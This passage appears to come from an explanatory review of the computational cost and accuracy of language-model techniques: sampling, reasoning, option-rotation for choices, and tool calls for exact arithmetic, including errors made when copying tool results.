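Sampling takes far fewer tokens than reasoning. At the rates that Kreitner and colleagues measured for GPT-5, 16 nearly immediate answers would take about 336 tokens, roughly 4 per cent of the number used for one answer with high reasoning. Weighting the samples by probability, as Lukasik and colleagues do, also requires the model's probabilities, which users of commercial models may not be able to see.

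For interval choices, the amount of computation depends mostly on how many orderings of the options the model reads. Four rounds with ten options take four passes through the model if it reads one ordering per round, or 40 if it reads every rotation. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of passes by stopping once one option was far enough ahead. On a question with 18 options, their stricter version needed 10.6 rotations on average.

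Reasoning takes time as well as tokens. When Duan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B predict answers to survey questions, reasoning raised its accuracy from 32.9 to 36.0 per cent but increased the average time per question from 7.1 to 103.4 seconds. Jev took half a second and scored 37.7 per cent. Sketchpad needs about a tenth of a second per step on a laptop, so adding two 1,000-digit numbers would take well over a minute.

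Running code is usually the easiest way to get an exact result. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations but still make mistakes. The calculation is exact, so the mistakes come from what the model writes before and after it. Mohsenvand trained a version of the small model to call the grid during a conversation. It made the call in 98.9 per cent of the cases that needed one, but set up the right calculation for only 92.8 per cent of word problems. The training also lowered the model's score on new school-level word problems by 5.8 percentage points.

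After the call, the model may still have to copy the result into its answer. Copying is easier than calculating because every digit is already in the text, but the model can still make mistakes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Skipping a zero, for example, can make the number ten times too small. Software can avoid these errors by inserting the result directly into the reply.
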